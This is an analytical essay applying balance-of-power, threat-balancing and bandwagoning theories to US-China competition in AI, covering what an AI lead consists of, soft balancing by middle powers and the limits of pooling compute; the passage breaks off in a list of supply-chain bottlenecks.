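# Balance-of-power theory and the race for artificial intelligence among great powers

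## Balance-of-power theory and what counts as an AI lead

Balance-of-power theory is one of the oldest explanations of how states treat each other. It holds that when one state grows strong enough to threaten the independence of others, they resist by building up their own strength or by joining forces. The Renaissance historian Francesco Guicciardini described how Naples, Milan and Florence allied against Venice, which was stronger than any one of them but much weaker than the three together. In 1713 the negotiators at Utrecht wrote a "proper balance of forces" into a peace treaty to keep the crowns of France and Spain apart. Both examples come from *Balancing and the balance of power, part 1* (2005), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva.

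Balance-of-power theory can now be applied to artificial intelligence (AI). American companies build most of the strongest AI systems, Chinese companies come next, and many governments expect the technology to matter for both wealth and war. If the theory is right, other states should be working to offset the leader's power. But they might instead side with the leader, maintain ties with both sides, or find the lead too large for resistance to help. Telling these outcomes apart requires being clear about what the theory claims and what a lead in AI consists of.

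### From anarchy to balancing

Balance-of-power theory belongs to realism, the family of theories that explains state conduct by the pursuit of security or power under anarchy. Anarchy here means the absence of any authority above states that can protect them or enforce their agreements. A state under attack has no police to call, and it cannot count on its neighbours' goodwill because it cannot be certain what they intend. McCallion (2024) describes this starting point in *Grand strategy*, an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities.

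In this condition, a state's safety depends on its power relative to others. A country that doubles its army becomes less safe if its neighbour triples its own at the same time. For the same reason, a government might worry about another country's progress in AI even when that progress makes everyone richer.

It also produces the security dilemma, which Jervis (1978) defined in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* as the tendency of policies that make one state safer to make others less safe. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Jervis's point was that states whose goals are basically compatible can still end up competing and fighting. McCallion's example is the land-based missile, which enemy missiles can destroy on the ground. A cautious state therefore buys many more than it needs, so that some will survive a first strike. Its neighbour sees only a growing arsenal and buys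 more too.

Jervis used the prisoner's dilemma to work out what makes states more likely to cooperate. In that game, each player gains by exploiting the other, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual exploitation. Cooperation becomes more likely when being exploited does little harm, exploiting the other brings little gain, mutual cooperation brings large benefits, failing to cooperate does great harm, and each side expects the other to cooperate. The first condition looks hard to meet in AI, at least to anyone who thinks that a state that held back while its rival pressed on might never catch up. It is also hard to tell what AI equipment is for, because the same chips can train a model to read medical scans or to find flaws in another country's software.

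Kenneth Waltz, in the 1979 book *Theory of International Politics*, built these ideas into a theory of the international system as a whole. The argument goes like this:

1. No authority stands above states, so nobody will reliably rescue a state in danger.
2. States want at least to survive as independent states. Some want a great deal more, but the argument does not need them to.
3. Each state must therefore rely on whatever means it can muster for itself, which Waltz called self-help.
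4. Whether those means suffice depends on what others have, so states watch relative capabilities and put security ahead of other goals.
5. When one state pulls far enough ahead to subordinate the rest, the others can protect themselves by expanding their own capabilities or by combining.
6. States that neglect this become marginal, and competition pushes the others towards what works.
7. Across the system, balances of power therefore form again and again, whether or not anybody was aiming at one.

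Most of the disagreement is about the fifth step. A weaker state could also protect itself by joining the strong one. Waltz answered that the strong state is the threat, because once it has won, nothing restrains it from turning on its junior partners. Most scholars have accepted this, but *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) points out that most statesmen have not. In 1947, for example, Dean Acheson told the American cabinet that if Greece fell into the Soviet orbit, the effects would spread to Turkey, Italy, France and all of Western Europe.

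A good deal of policy depends on who is right. If states resist a rising power, its successes create opposition, and other states can risk letting it overreach. If they align with it instead, each success makes the next one easier. An AI lead would likewise either shrink as other states resisted the leader or grow as they aligned with it.

Waltz acknowledged the theory's limits in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, writing that "structures shape and shove; they do not determine the actions of states." A dominant state can suppress balancing among its followers, as the United States did in Western Europe. The theory also predicts that a disrupted balance will return, but not when. This matters more for AI than for the slow rise and fall of empires, because a balance that returns in thirty years would be of little use to a state whose rival gains a decisive lead in five. Segal, in *The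 AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks) could be three to five years away if current trends in scaling hold, as many heads of leading laboratories believe they will.

### Three claims under one name

Writers use "balance of power" for at least three claims. One concerns conduct: states try to balance against the strongest. Another concerns outcomes: roughly even distributions of power tend to form, and no state dominates for long. There is also a claim about war, that an even distribution makes for peace. (To add to the muddle, the phrase often just means the distribution of power, however lopsided. A headline about "the AI balance of power" need not imply that anything is in balance.)

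One of these claims can be true when another is false. States can try to balance and fail, as the kingdoms of ancient China did when they formed leagues against the state of Qin, which conquered them all. A balance can also form without any state trying to create one. One reason Waltz gives for thinking that a single power's dominance never lasts is that dominant states weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad. In AI, a company that publishes its best model to win customers narrows the gap for everyone who downloads it, even if no government is resisting another.

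Balancing does not always prevent war. By 1914, the European powers had formed two coalitions of comparable strength, and they still went to war. Conversely, an even distribution of power might keep the peace whenever it exists but rarely exist, because states seldom try to create one.

Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of four books on the subject, similarly distinguished between theories of balancing, theories of power balances and balance-of-power theory. Nexon concluded that the books gave strong reasons not to treat equilibrium as the normal condition of international politics, and that a broader definition of balancing would not overcome the growing evidence against the theory.

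Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, defend balance-of-power theory by arguing that it was never universal and that its main propositions hold only for some kinds of international system. They therefore reject the common scholarly reading that great powers almost always balance against the leading state, and they see no puzzle in the lack of a coalition against the United States after the Cold War. This defence is reasonable, but it means that anyone who applies the theory to AI has to show that AI competition is the kind of setting where it holds, and cannot simply point to the coalitions against Napoleon.

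The distinction also limits what any piece of evidence can show. A surge in government spending on chips is evidence about how states behave, while a shrinking gap between American and Chinese models is evidence about whether balances form. The gap may have narrowed for reasons unrelated to the spending, and neither development is evidence that the result will be peaceful.

### What a state can do about a stronger one

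Resistance is only part of the menu. The examples in the right-hand column below are hypothetical.

| Conduct | What the state does | How it could look in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Internal balancing | Builds up its own capabilities to offset a stronger state | Pays for domestic chip plants that cannot yet compete on price |
| External balancing | Combines with other states to offset a stronger state | Pools computing power and research with others outside the leader's control |
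| Soft balancing | Constrains a stronger state by institutions, diplomacy or economic measures, without a military build-up or alliance | Backs international rules that bind the leader's companies hardest |
| Bandwagoning | Aligns with the stronger or more threatening state, for safety or for gain | Adopts the leader's chips and models in return for access and protection |
| Hedging | Keeps useful ties with rival powers at once so as to avoid committing to either | Rents American computing power while its companies build on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run |
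| Buck-passing | Leaves other states to bear the cost of resisting | Waits for a larger neighbour to fund an alternative |

All of these are ways to deal with a state that is ahead but can still be checked. Hegemony means that one state is so strong that no other state or likely coalition can check it. McCallion describes the history of modern Europe as a series of failed attempts at hegemony, from the Habsburgs through Napoleon to Nazi Germany, each defeated by a coalition.

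Theorists have disagreed about what bandwagoning is. The older literature treated it as the opposite of balancing: a frightened state gives in to the threat instead of resisting it. Schweller thought this too narrow. He argued that states balance to avoid losing what they have but usually bandwagon to get something they want, so bandwagoning, unlike balancing, doesn't require a serious external threat. This fits AI rather well, since much of what the leader has to offer is a product that people want to buy, and a government that signs up for American models may not fear the United States at all.

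Buck-passing is hard to see from outside, because a state that leaves balancing to others looks much like one that has noticed no problem. It can also make balancing fail even when everyone wants it to succeed. Christensen and Snyder, in *Chain gangs and passed bucks*, contrast it with the opposite error, chain-ganging, in which states bind themselves so tightly to an ally that they follow it into a war they did not choose. They saw both as hazards of a world with several great powers. They also noted a tension in how people use Waltz's theory, which concerns patterns in the whole system, such as the recurrence of war, but which others have used to predict what particular states will do.

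Soft balancing is the loosest of these terms, and the risk is that every quarrel with a powerful state comes to count as an example. A European regulator who fines an American company for breaking privacy law may simply care about privacy. The term is useful only when a measure is meant to limit the leader's strength or its freedom to use that strength. Nexon advised against using the terms "hard" and "soft" balancing at all, though not against studying non-military forms of balancing.

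The number of great powers also affects which actions matter most. McCallion notes that during the Cold War, American and Soviet efforts to win over other countries generally mattered less than what each built for itself, because no third great power could tip the balance. Segal describes the AI world as bipolar in the same sense. If so, China's own build-up is the first place to look for balancing against the United States, and the choices of smaller states matter less to the overall balance. This inference is weakened by the fact that a few smaller states make chips, or chipmaking machines, that neither power could quickly replace.

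### Threat, and the danger of parity

Stephen Walt made the most influential amendment to Waltz's theory, arguing that states balance against threats rather than against power as such. In Schweller's summary, the level of threat a state poses depends on its aggregate power, its geographic proximity, its offensive capability, and how aggressive its intentions appear. Because power is only one of these factors, Walt can explain cases that Waltz's theory explains poorly. For example, the winning coalitions in both world wars were far larger than they needed to be to match Germany's strength, which makes more sense if Germany frightened nearly everyone.

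Walt (2000), in *Keeping the World "Off-Balance"*, applied the same reasoning to the period after the Cold War, arguing that power alone could not explain why efforts to balance the United States had been so feeble. Walt attributed this partly to other states not finding the country very threatening. He also drew on the theory of collective goods. Restraining a dominant state benefits everyone who worries about it, so each would rather leave the effort to others.

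The four components apply slightly differently to AI. Computing power and economic use of the technology add to aggregate power. Offensive capability depends on what a state does with its models, for instance whether it uses them to break into foreign networks. Proximity may matter less than usual, because cyberattacks do not lose strength with distance as armies do. The weakening of armies over distance is one reason NATO's eastern members fear Russia more than its western members do. Finally, a third country could see two states with identical models very differently if it trusts the intentions of only one.

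Intentions are the awkward component of Walt's theory. Schweller recounts an exchange about the 1930s, which the political scientist Robert Kaufman argued should be an easy case for the theory but is one it fails, because Hitler gave ample warning and the democracies were slow to respond. Walt replied that Hitler's aims remained ambiguous until the Munich agreement, and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. Schweller found the reply convincing. However, it also shows that the theory can be made to fit either outcome, since one can infer that states perceived a threat if they balanced and thought the intentions unclear if they did not. Avoiding this circularity in the case of AI requires evidence of what governments feared that is independent of what they then did.

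Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski introduced in the 1958 textbook *World Politics*, is a more direct challenge. Waltz saw unbalanced power as the danger and expected weaker states to worry about a dominant one even if it behaved with restraint. Organski held nearly the opposite view, that war is more likely when power is evenly spread and peace is safest when the states content with the existing order are well ahead of those that are not. The danger comes when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the leader. Part of the later reasoning is that a rising state cannot credibly promise to keep today's bargain once it is stronger, and the declining state knows this.

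If China closes the gap in AI, believers in the balance of power can take some comfort, while Organski's followers would fear the years of near-equality most. The historical record does not settle the disagreement. Xinru Ma and David Kang object in *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024) that nearly all the cases behind power transition theory are European and later than 1820, which is a thin base for a general law about a Chinese challenge to the United States. The two theories also conflict less than they first appear to. Organski disputed that an even distribution of power brings peace, but states might still try to balance, and might make the world more dangerous if they succeed.

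### The parts of an AI lead

A lead in AI can mean a lead in frontier models, compute or adoption, and a state may be ahead in one and behind in another. Frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, get the headlines. They depend on compute, which is the computing power available for training and running models, together with the ability to make or buy the chips that supply it. Adoption is how much a country's companies, public services and armed forces actually use AI in their work.

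These parts depend only loosely on one another. Building frontier models requires compute, but compute does not guarantee them, and a country can adopt AI widely using models built elsewhere. The parts also differ in how easily a rival could take them away. A supplier can stop shipping chips, and a company can cut off access to a model on its own servers, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The skill of an army that has reorganised itself around AI is even harder to embargo, though it is slow to build.

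Analysts therefore need to say which part of an AI lead a government is responding to. A government that fears being cut off will want chips and data centres on its own soil, while one that fears defeat in war should care more about adoption in the rival's armed forces and may not worry much about who has the top-ranked model.

Waltz counted capabilities as belonging to states, but in the United States private companies hold most of the capabilities relevant to AI. Segal reports that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, against about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The government cannot simply command these companies. In the winter of 2025–26 Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, fell out with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain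 risk while the armed forces were still using its Claude model in operations in Iran. Segal thinks the Chinese Communist Party has firmer control of its technology companies, and counts that as an advantage. If that is right, comparing the two countries' companies somewhat overstates the American state's lead over the Chinese state.

In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models are American, and the best Chinese ones trail by some months. The American lead in compute has been wider. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips as of May 2025, and China had 15 percent. Everyone else is far behind; Europe produced three notable models in 2024, compared with forty in the United States and fifteen in China. Segal calls the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea middle AI powers. Each hopes to gain an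 edge in some part of the supply chain, and hopes that using AI well will count for as much as inventing it. Adoption is the hardest part to rank because it has no measure comparable to a count of models or chips.

### Telling balancing from ordinary commercial policy

A government that trains engineers, attracts chip makers and builds data centres may be trying to offset another country's lead in AI, or it may only want economic growth. The same is true of almost every other policy it could use to offset that lead. Counting all such policies as balancing would make balance-of-power theory impossible to refute, but excluding them all would leave almost no evidence that could support it.

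A usable test is to ask what the government would have done if it had no fear of what the leading state could do with its lead, but the commercial opportunity, domestic lobbying and electricity prices were the same. Anything it would still have done is ordinary policy, including copying the leader because the leader has shown that there is money in it. The rest of what it did is a response to the leader's strength, and only this part can be balancing. It might instead be bandwagoning or hedging, since fear can drive a state to those too.

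We can't observe what a government would have done without the leader, but the two motives leave different evidence. Cost is probably the best evidence, because a government that is balancing will pay for things the market would not, such as spare capacity or domestic chips that are slower and more expensive than imported ones. Timing also helps, since a programme that begins a month after the leader restricts exports is more likely to be balancing than one that follows a fall in chip prices. Officials' statements are weaker evidence, because a ministry may cite national security to win a subsidy, while a government that depends on the leader may avoid mentioning it.

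Suppose a middle power's government puts $2 billion into a national data centre (the numbers are invented), and local demand for computing would have justified $1.2 billion of this on the sort of terms the government offers a car factory. That $1.2 billion is commercial policy. The other $800 million is internal balancing, on a small scale, if the government spends it because ministers fear losing access to foreign services. It might buy chips from a second supplier at a premium and a reserve of computing power for the defence ministry. The fear would have some basis, since Segal warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over tax or content moderation. If the government instead spends the $800 million because the site lies in a marginal constituency, the spending has nothing to do with the balance of power.

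The terms of the deal can also change the classification. Suppose an American company runs the centre on American chips, and the government promises in exchange to keep Chinese equipment out. Towards the United States this is bandwagoning, though ministers may well call it AI sovereignty, meaning national control over the technology. It may also be external balancing against China, if the government fears China. So the classification has to name the state that the government is balancing against or bandwagoning with. For many American allies, the state that leads in AI is not the one that looks most threatening.

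Balancing can fail. Segal doubts that middle powers can achieve AI sovereignty, given the energy, chips and capital that frontier models require. If the new centre ends up half empty, with chips two generations behind, the government that paid the extra $800 million will still have been balancing, but it will not have shifted the balance of power.

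## The case that states will balance against the leader

Realists expect states to balance against a leader in AI because they fear what it could do. A state with a large enough lead might be able to disarm or coerce the others, and they could not be sure that it never would, so those able to respond would do so. Only the United States and China are close to the frontier, so the main response to an American lead would be for China to build up its own capabilities.

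The realist claim that an AI lead threatens any state's survival is currently the least supported of these steps.

### When a lead threatens survival

Military superiority alone has not been enough to provoke balancing. In 2004–05 the United States accounted for more than 47 percent of the world's military spending, yet China, Russia, France, Germany and India neither raised their defence budgets significantly nor formed an alliance against it. T. V. Paul argued in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005) that they held back because none of them feared losing its sovereignty. He treats that fear as necessary for hard balancing, meaning arms build-ups and military alliances. Lieber and Alexander, in *Waiting for Balancing* (2005), likewise argued that states did not balance because American strategy threatened only a few regimes and terrorist groups.

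Paul gave three reasons why the major powers felt safe from conquest. Nuclear weapons protected those that had them. The United States had stayed out of separatist conflicts in China, India and Russia. And the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan had shown that even a superpower cannot hold a country for long against determined local resistance. An AI lead would probably have to undermine one of these protections, most obviously nuclear deterrence, before it caused hard balancing.

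*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this might happen. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could lead quickly to superintelligence if AI systems took over improving AI. Some analysts worry that the first state to develop superintelligence could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The rival's nuclear weapons would then no longer deter it. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees, arguing that rivals could thwart these methods with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

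Even if Fearon is right, states might balance against the leader, spending heavily to insure against even a small chance of losing their deterrents. But Paul observed in 2005 that American plans for missile defences had produced no major balancing from China or Russia, even though the defences would compromise both countries' deterrents if they ever worked. This may be because the systems were not yet fully operational. Superintelligence is further from deployment than those interceptors were, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction until they see concrete evidence.

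He, Wivel and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding change in times of crises*, accept that a foolproof offensive capability in the hands of one great power would change world politics, but they think such a capability is unlikely in the near term because advanced technologies spread so fast. The present American lead in frontier models doesn't obviously endanger any state's existence, so states would balance against it out of fear of what it could become.

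### Why the leader cannot reassure its rivals

Realists doubt that a leader can do much to calm these fears by promising restraint. Waltz argued that even among democracies, today's friend may be tomorrow's enemy. John Mearsheimer went further in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), arguing that great powers can always hurt each other and can never be certain of each other's intentions, so the safest course is to gain as much power as possible.

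Waltz thought that amassing power would often backfire, because too much power in one place provokes opposition. Schweller quotes the line "In international politics, success leads to failure." A state that is behind in AI might settle for a capability good enough to protect itself if Waltz is right, but would try to overtake the leader if Mearsheimer is right. On Mearsheimer's view, the leader would also never think its lead was wide enough.

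AI makes reassurance harder in at least one way. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. Even a foreign government that fully trusted the current president would not know who would control the system in ten years. They also raise the possibility that AGI could help states monitor arms control agreements and make binding commitments. If this worked, it would considerably weaken the realist argument, but a state that is behind may be reluctant to rely on monitoring by the leader's own systems.

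Mearsheimer's work supports this argument less than it first appears to. Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, point out that his version of balance-of-power theory covers only great powers that share a landmass. It does not predict balancing against an offshore power such as the United States, because armies have difficulty conquering across oceans. Mearsheimer even attributed the growing independence of America's allies to their fear that it might abandon them. Anyone using his theory to predict balancing against an American lead in AI has to show that oceans offer less protection against AI than against armies.

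### Walt's four components, applied to AI

Walt's theory helps here, since it treats distance as only one of the things that make a state threatening.

**Aggregate power.** Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, model the resources that a country needs for its own AI: specialised chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. A shortage of any one limits the use of the others, so a country with plenty of chips may still stall for lack of electricity. They suggest measuring national power in AI by a country's total computing power and its number of frontier models, counting both the latest generation and earlier ones. A state that watches only the published rankings of models would miss much of this, and a rival's new power stations might be a better guide to the rival's capabilities in three years.

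**Proximity.** Distance weakens armies by stretching their supply lines, but it does not weaken cyberattacks. An AI leader is therefore close to every state in its ability to do this kind of harm, and the oceans that made American power seem less dangerous give little protection against it. Software cannot occupy a city, however, and geography still matters for the equipment AI runs on. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's use of drones against data centres, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which lies next to China.

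A coalition might be harder to form now that distance no longer limits a threat. States bordering a conqueror had the most to fear and the strongest reason to act first. When a digital threat reaches every state equally, none has more reason than the others to move first, so each may wait.

**Offensive capability** gains most of the importance that proximity loses. When distance no longer protects a target, the danger depends mainly on what the attacker's systems can do once they reach it. Analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues fear that AI could help attackers break through cyber defences, interfere with military command systems or invent biological weapons. Software is also easy to copy, so a method that works against one network might soon work against thousands. And because the same chips serve civilian and hostile purposes, an attack might come without any troop movements to give warning.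 These dangers would be less frightening if AI helped defenders more than attackers, for example by finding and repairing flaws before anyone exploited them, but nobody has settled which side it will help more.

An official in Beijing could find plenty of reasons for alarm about American intentions. Donald Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to stay ahead and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that his proposal seemed to assume that Washington could either intimidate Beijing or disarm and overthrow its government. Yet the United States has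 also repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government bent on subduing China would have little reason to do.

Three of the components, then, give China reason to worry, and proximity does little to reassure it. An American ally faces the same computing power and software but usually sees American intentions as less threatening. Walt's theory therefore predicts much stronger balancing from China than from Japan or Germany, even if all three are equally far behind.

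### Why China's response would be mainly internal

Waltz argued that states in a world of several great powers rely on both their own efforts and alliances, and that they struggle to judge how strong and united a coalition would be. In a two-power contest, such as the Cold War, allies matter less. In AI, no partner has a frontier model that it could lend to China. Buck-passing, or leaving the work of catching up to others, can undermine a coalition, but it is hardly an option for the only serious challenger. Internal balancing by China is therefore the theory's safest prediction, although some argue that a large enough lead would make any response futile.

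Rendall and colleagues argue that the mere possibility of one state dominating through superintelligence could set off an intense security dilemma and an arms race, and that American efforts to win could provoke China into competing harder. However, they find that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid giving it a reason to start. They are warning about balancing that could happen, so their paper does not prove that balancing is already under way.

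Defenders of the theory can reply that the fear has not arrived yet, but this is reasonable only if they also specify what would count as its arrival. Evidence that AI systems were rapidly improving themselves would be a good candidate, since Rendall and colleagues think it would make a state that was behind more willing to risk even nuclear war. If China saw such evidence, had the means to respond and still did little, that would seriously weaken the theory.

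### Why allies' AI capabilities do not add up

The classic coalitions worked partly because allies can add their military forces together. If one ally has 20 divisions and another has 30, the enemy faces about 50, minus whatever the allies lose through poor coordination. Frontier AI models do not add up in this way. If three states each have a second-rank model, running all three at once does not produce the abilities of a better one.

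Clancy and Naugle make a similar point with fighter aircraft. A small fleet of fifth-generation jets would do well against a larger fleet of second-generation ones, because numbers do not make up for such a gap in quality. Allies could close the gap in AI only by committing their chips to the same training run, sharing data and putting their best researchers on one project.

Allies can add together some kinds of AI capability. With more chips between them, they can run more copies of a model, and all of them can fix a software flaw that one discovers. If one country has chips but too little electricity and another has electricity but too few chips, they might achieve far more together than the total of what they could achieve separately. But pooling may fall short when a coalition must reach a certain level of quality to offset the leader at all.

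Suppose that matching the leader's best model takes 60 units of computing power, and that a joint project wastes a tenth of what its members contribute. Country A can offer 30 units, B can offer 25, C can offer 15 and D can offer 20. (All the numbers in this example are invented, and it assumes that the members also share enough data and staff.)

| Countries that pool | Units contributed | Usable units | Do they match the leader? |
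|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55 | 49.5 | No |
| A, B and C | 70 | 63 | Yes |
| A, B and D | 75 | 67.5 | Yes |
| A, B, C and D | 90 | 81 | Yes |

In the coalition of A, B and C, C contributes the least, but if it abstains, the other two fall short and the balance fails. If the units were army divisions, A and B would still have 55 of them without C, which any attacker would have to take seriously.

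This also gives the leader a cheap way to break the coalition. Suppose joining would cost C $5 billion and bring it $8 billion in benefits, for a gain of $3 billion. The leader could offer C access to its own models, worth $4 billion to C, if C stays out. A and B could outbid this offer by paying C a little over $1 billion to join, and they would benefit from doing so. But the leader can raise its offer too, and letting one more country use an existing model probably costs the leader less than the access is worth to C.

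Adding D makes the coalition more robust but also makes buck-passing more tempting. A and B need only one of the two smaller countries, so C and D may each hope that the other will contribute. If both hold back, the project fails. This is Walt's collective goods problem again, except that here a little too much waiting can make the whole effort fail.

Acting together has drawbacks that don't appear in the table. The members must agree on where to put the data centre, who may use the model and who may see its parameters. Each additional member is another place where a spy could steal the model. Negotiations also take time, and if the requirement rises from 60 units to 120 before they end, even all four countries together will fall short.

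Those who expect balancing have some good replies. When every member is essential, none can benefit while leaving the work to others, so a small coalition may hold together better than a large one. A greater threat would also make allies more willing to accept the burdens of cooperation. They could choose a more modest goal, such as defending their networks, where partial contributions are still useful. Some coalitions could therefore work, but several countries that lack frontier capability would still find it hard to build it together. Alliances will probably achieve much less in AI than the wars against Napoleon might suggest.

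### Soft balancing by states without frontier models

States that can neither build a frontier model nor easily join a coalition to build one might still try to restrain the leader. Paul argued that second-tier powers had turned to this kind of soft balancing against the United States, and gave three conditions for it: the leader's power causes growing concern but does not yet seriously threaten their sovereignty; the leader supplies economic and security benefits that they can't simply replace; and the leader cannot easily retaliate, because their resistance is indirect or avoids a military challenge.

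Paul's main example is the Iraq war. France, Germany and Russia, with Chinese support, blocked United Nations Security Council authorisation for the 2003 invasion. They did not stop the invasion, but many potential allies of the United States withheld troops because the war lacked UN approval. Paul also counts a June 2004 resolution, which returned partial sovereignty to Iraq, as a partial victory for their diplomacy. Russia and China had also prevented UN approval for NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo, which went ahead anyway.

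Paul's first two conditions fit the position of many countries in AI rather well. These countries may dislike depending on American models and chips, but they do not fear invasion and could not quickly find substitutes. The condition about retaliation fits less well, because an AI supplier can restrict access to its services without using military force. Paul's argument therefore predicts cautious resistance through groups of countries and general rules. A middle power might support international testing requirements for frontier models or join others in negotiating guaranteed access. A country that makes something the leader needs, such as chipmaking equipment, could also threaten to withhold it.

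In *Soft balancing in the regions*, Paul, He and Wivel (2025) expect smaller states to favour soft balancing because they lack the material strength for hard balancing. Working through institutions confers legitimacy, takes relatively few resources and leaves room to change course. The method has sometimes worked, and Paul and colleagues cite research by Max Paul Friedman and Tom Long on Latin American states, which campaigned between 1898 and 1936 for norms against American military intervention and helped produce a change in American policy that lasted into the 1950s. Soft balancing also failed badly when the League of Nations tried to restrain Japan, Germany and Italy in the 1930s.

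Paul and colleagues argue that the level of threat largely determines which method states choose, with existential threats often producing hard balancing and lesser ones soft balancing. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, argued that soft balancing could lead to hard balancing if American policy stayed aggressive, because diplomatic resistance could prepare the ground for military opposition. Most middle powers in AI would soon run into the problem of pooling if they tried to make this shift. A voting bloc would not give a country that feared for its survival a frontier model, so the country would probably have to seek China's help or accept the leader's terms.

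### Is soft balancing only diplomacy?

Brooks and Wohlforth think that scholars use "soft balancing" as a grand name for ordinary bargaining. America's allies were obstructing its policies long before it became the only superpower. In the decade after the Cuban missile crisis, France left NATO's military command and bought large amounts of American gold to undermine the monetary system, and the major European allies declined to help in Vietnam. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that an action counts as balancing only if the state would not have taken it had the United States been less powerful, and if it promises to make the state more secure against that power.

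Brooks and Wohlforth offer four other explanations for apparent balancing that an analyst should rule out: economic interest, regional security, sincere disagreement about policy, and domestic politics. They argue, for example, that Russia sold arms to China and India because it desperately needed to slow the decline of its arms industry, though the sales looked like an effort to shift military power away from the United States. The treaty that Russia and China signed in 2001 contained no mutual defence clause, and neither country let the partnership seriously damage its relations with Washington.

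The criticism is especially strong in AI, where all these motives are common. A European government might propose mandatory outside safety tests for frontier models to help local companies, protect the region from cybercrime, prevent accidents or please voters who dislike American technology firms. Speeches would not be enough to establish its motive because, as Brooks and Wohlforth note, politicians may talk of restraining American dominance to gain bargaining power or domestic support.

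Paul and colleagues reply that soft balancing is more than everyday friction. To count as soft balancing, they argue, states must use institutions, diplomacy or sanctions deliberately and consistently over time to constrain a threatening power. They admit early scholars defined the concept too loosely. They also object that critics treat only successful policies as real strategies, although hard balancing often fails too.

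The point about failure is right, so opposition to the Iraq war can't be dismissed merely because the invasion went ahead. The tighter definition helps less, because an observer still has to show that a policy is a deliberate response to the leader's power. Here too, the better evidence is what governments will give up to constrain the leader, which is the test Brooks and Wohlforth apply. A country would fail that test if it signed a declaration about digital independence while renewing its American cloud contract.

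## The case that most states will align or hedge

A government may have good reason to renew its American cloud contract, because nothing it could build on its own would offset the American lead in AI, while American chips and models would be useful to it immediately. If most governments are in this position, most states will side with the United States or keep ties with both it and China, and only China will seriously try to balance against American power.

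### Yielding to a threat and joining for gain

A state can bandwagon out of fear or for gain. Walt focused on fear in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), which found balancing far more common than bandwagoning. In his account, the weaker state makes lopsided concessions to the state that threatens it, accepts a subordinate role and tolerates its new partner's illegitimate conduct, hoping the partner will attack someone else.

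Schweller replied that this is capitulation. Walt had mentioned a second motive, sharing the spoils of victory, but he tested his theory only on states that faced a significant external threat. His sample therefore left out states that joined the stronger side simply to gain something, which made balancing look more common than it is. Schweller found many such states. In 1670, for example, Charles II of England agreed to join Louis XIV's attack on the Dutch in exchange for £225,000 a year and territory around the Scheldt estuary.

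Schweller also notes that states sometimes join a side because they think it represents the future. This type of bandwagoning fits AI better than joining to share conquered territory, since AI offers none. In his view, the Soviet Union's success with Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, won over more countries than Soviet military pressure ever could. A series of impressive AI models might likewise draw countries to the United States or China.

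Such followers may not be loyal. Walt concluded that foreign aid is not by itself a powerful cause of alignment, and cheap access to models is a kind of aid. A government that joined for the technology could leave if somebody else offered better terms.

### Which states would yield?

Walt thought bandwagoning somewhat more likely when a state is too weak to affect the outcome, when it has no available allies, or when a war is nearly decided. Nearly every state except the United States and China is too weak in frontier models to affect the outcome of the AI race. A few are strong elsewhere in the supply chain. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment.

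In principle, states could find allies to balance with. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a group of allied democracies could build its own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years, which the G7 countries could afford without the United States. But their finance ministries would have to borrow the money for a speculative venture with no business case, and the United States could use coercion against the project. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he concludes that the project probably won't happen. China is the other possible partner, but it is the danger that Japan and Taiwan want protection from.

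So many states meet two of Walt's conditions, but not the third, because the contest between the United States and China is not yet decided. However, Walt's conditions concern states that face a threat, and most middle powers do not expect the United States to attack them. This could change, since Leicht suggests that a dominant power might one day want a weaker country's land, a military base or a resource, and that a country without economic leverage could do very little about it. A government that gave in to such a demand would be bandwagoning in Walt's sense. For now, Schweller's motive explains more of what middle powers have reason to do.

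### Choosing a form of dependence

Most governments could not do without foreign AI technology even if they wanted to. Johannes Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), goes through the layers that an AI industry needs and finds bottlenecks throughout:

- The Taiwanese company TSMC makes an estimated 92 percent of the most advanced chips.
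- ASML supplies almost all of the lithography machines that print the circuits on chips.
- China has about 90 percent of the capacity for refining rare earths, which the electronics industry needs.
- Private companies, most of them American, control about 80 percent of AI computing capacity.
- By some estimates, fewer than 1,000 people are capable of building and advancing frontier models.

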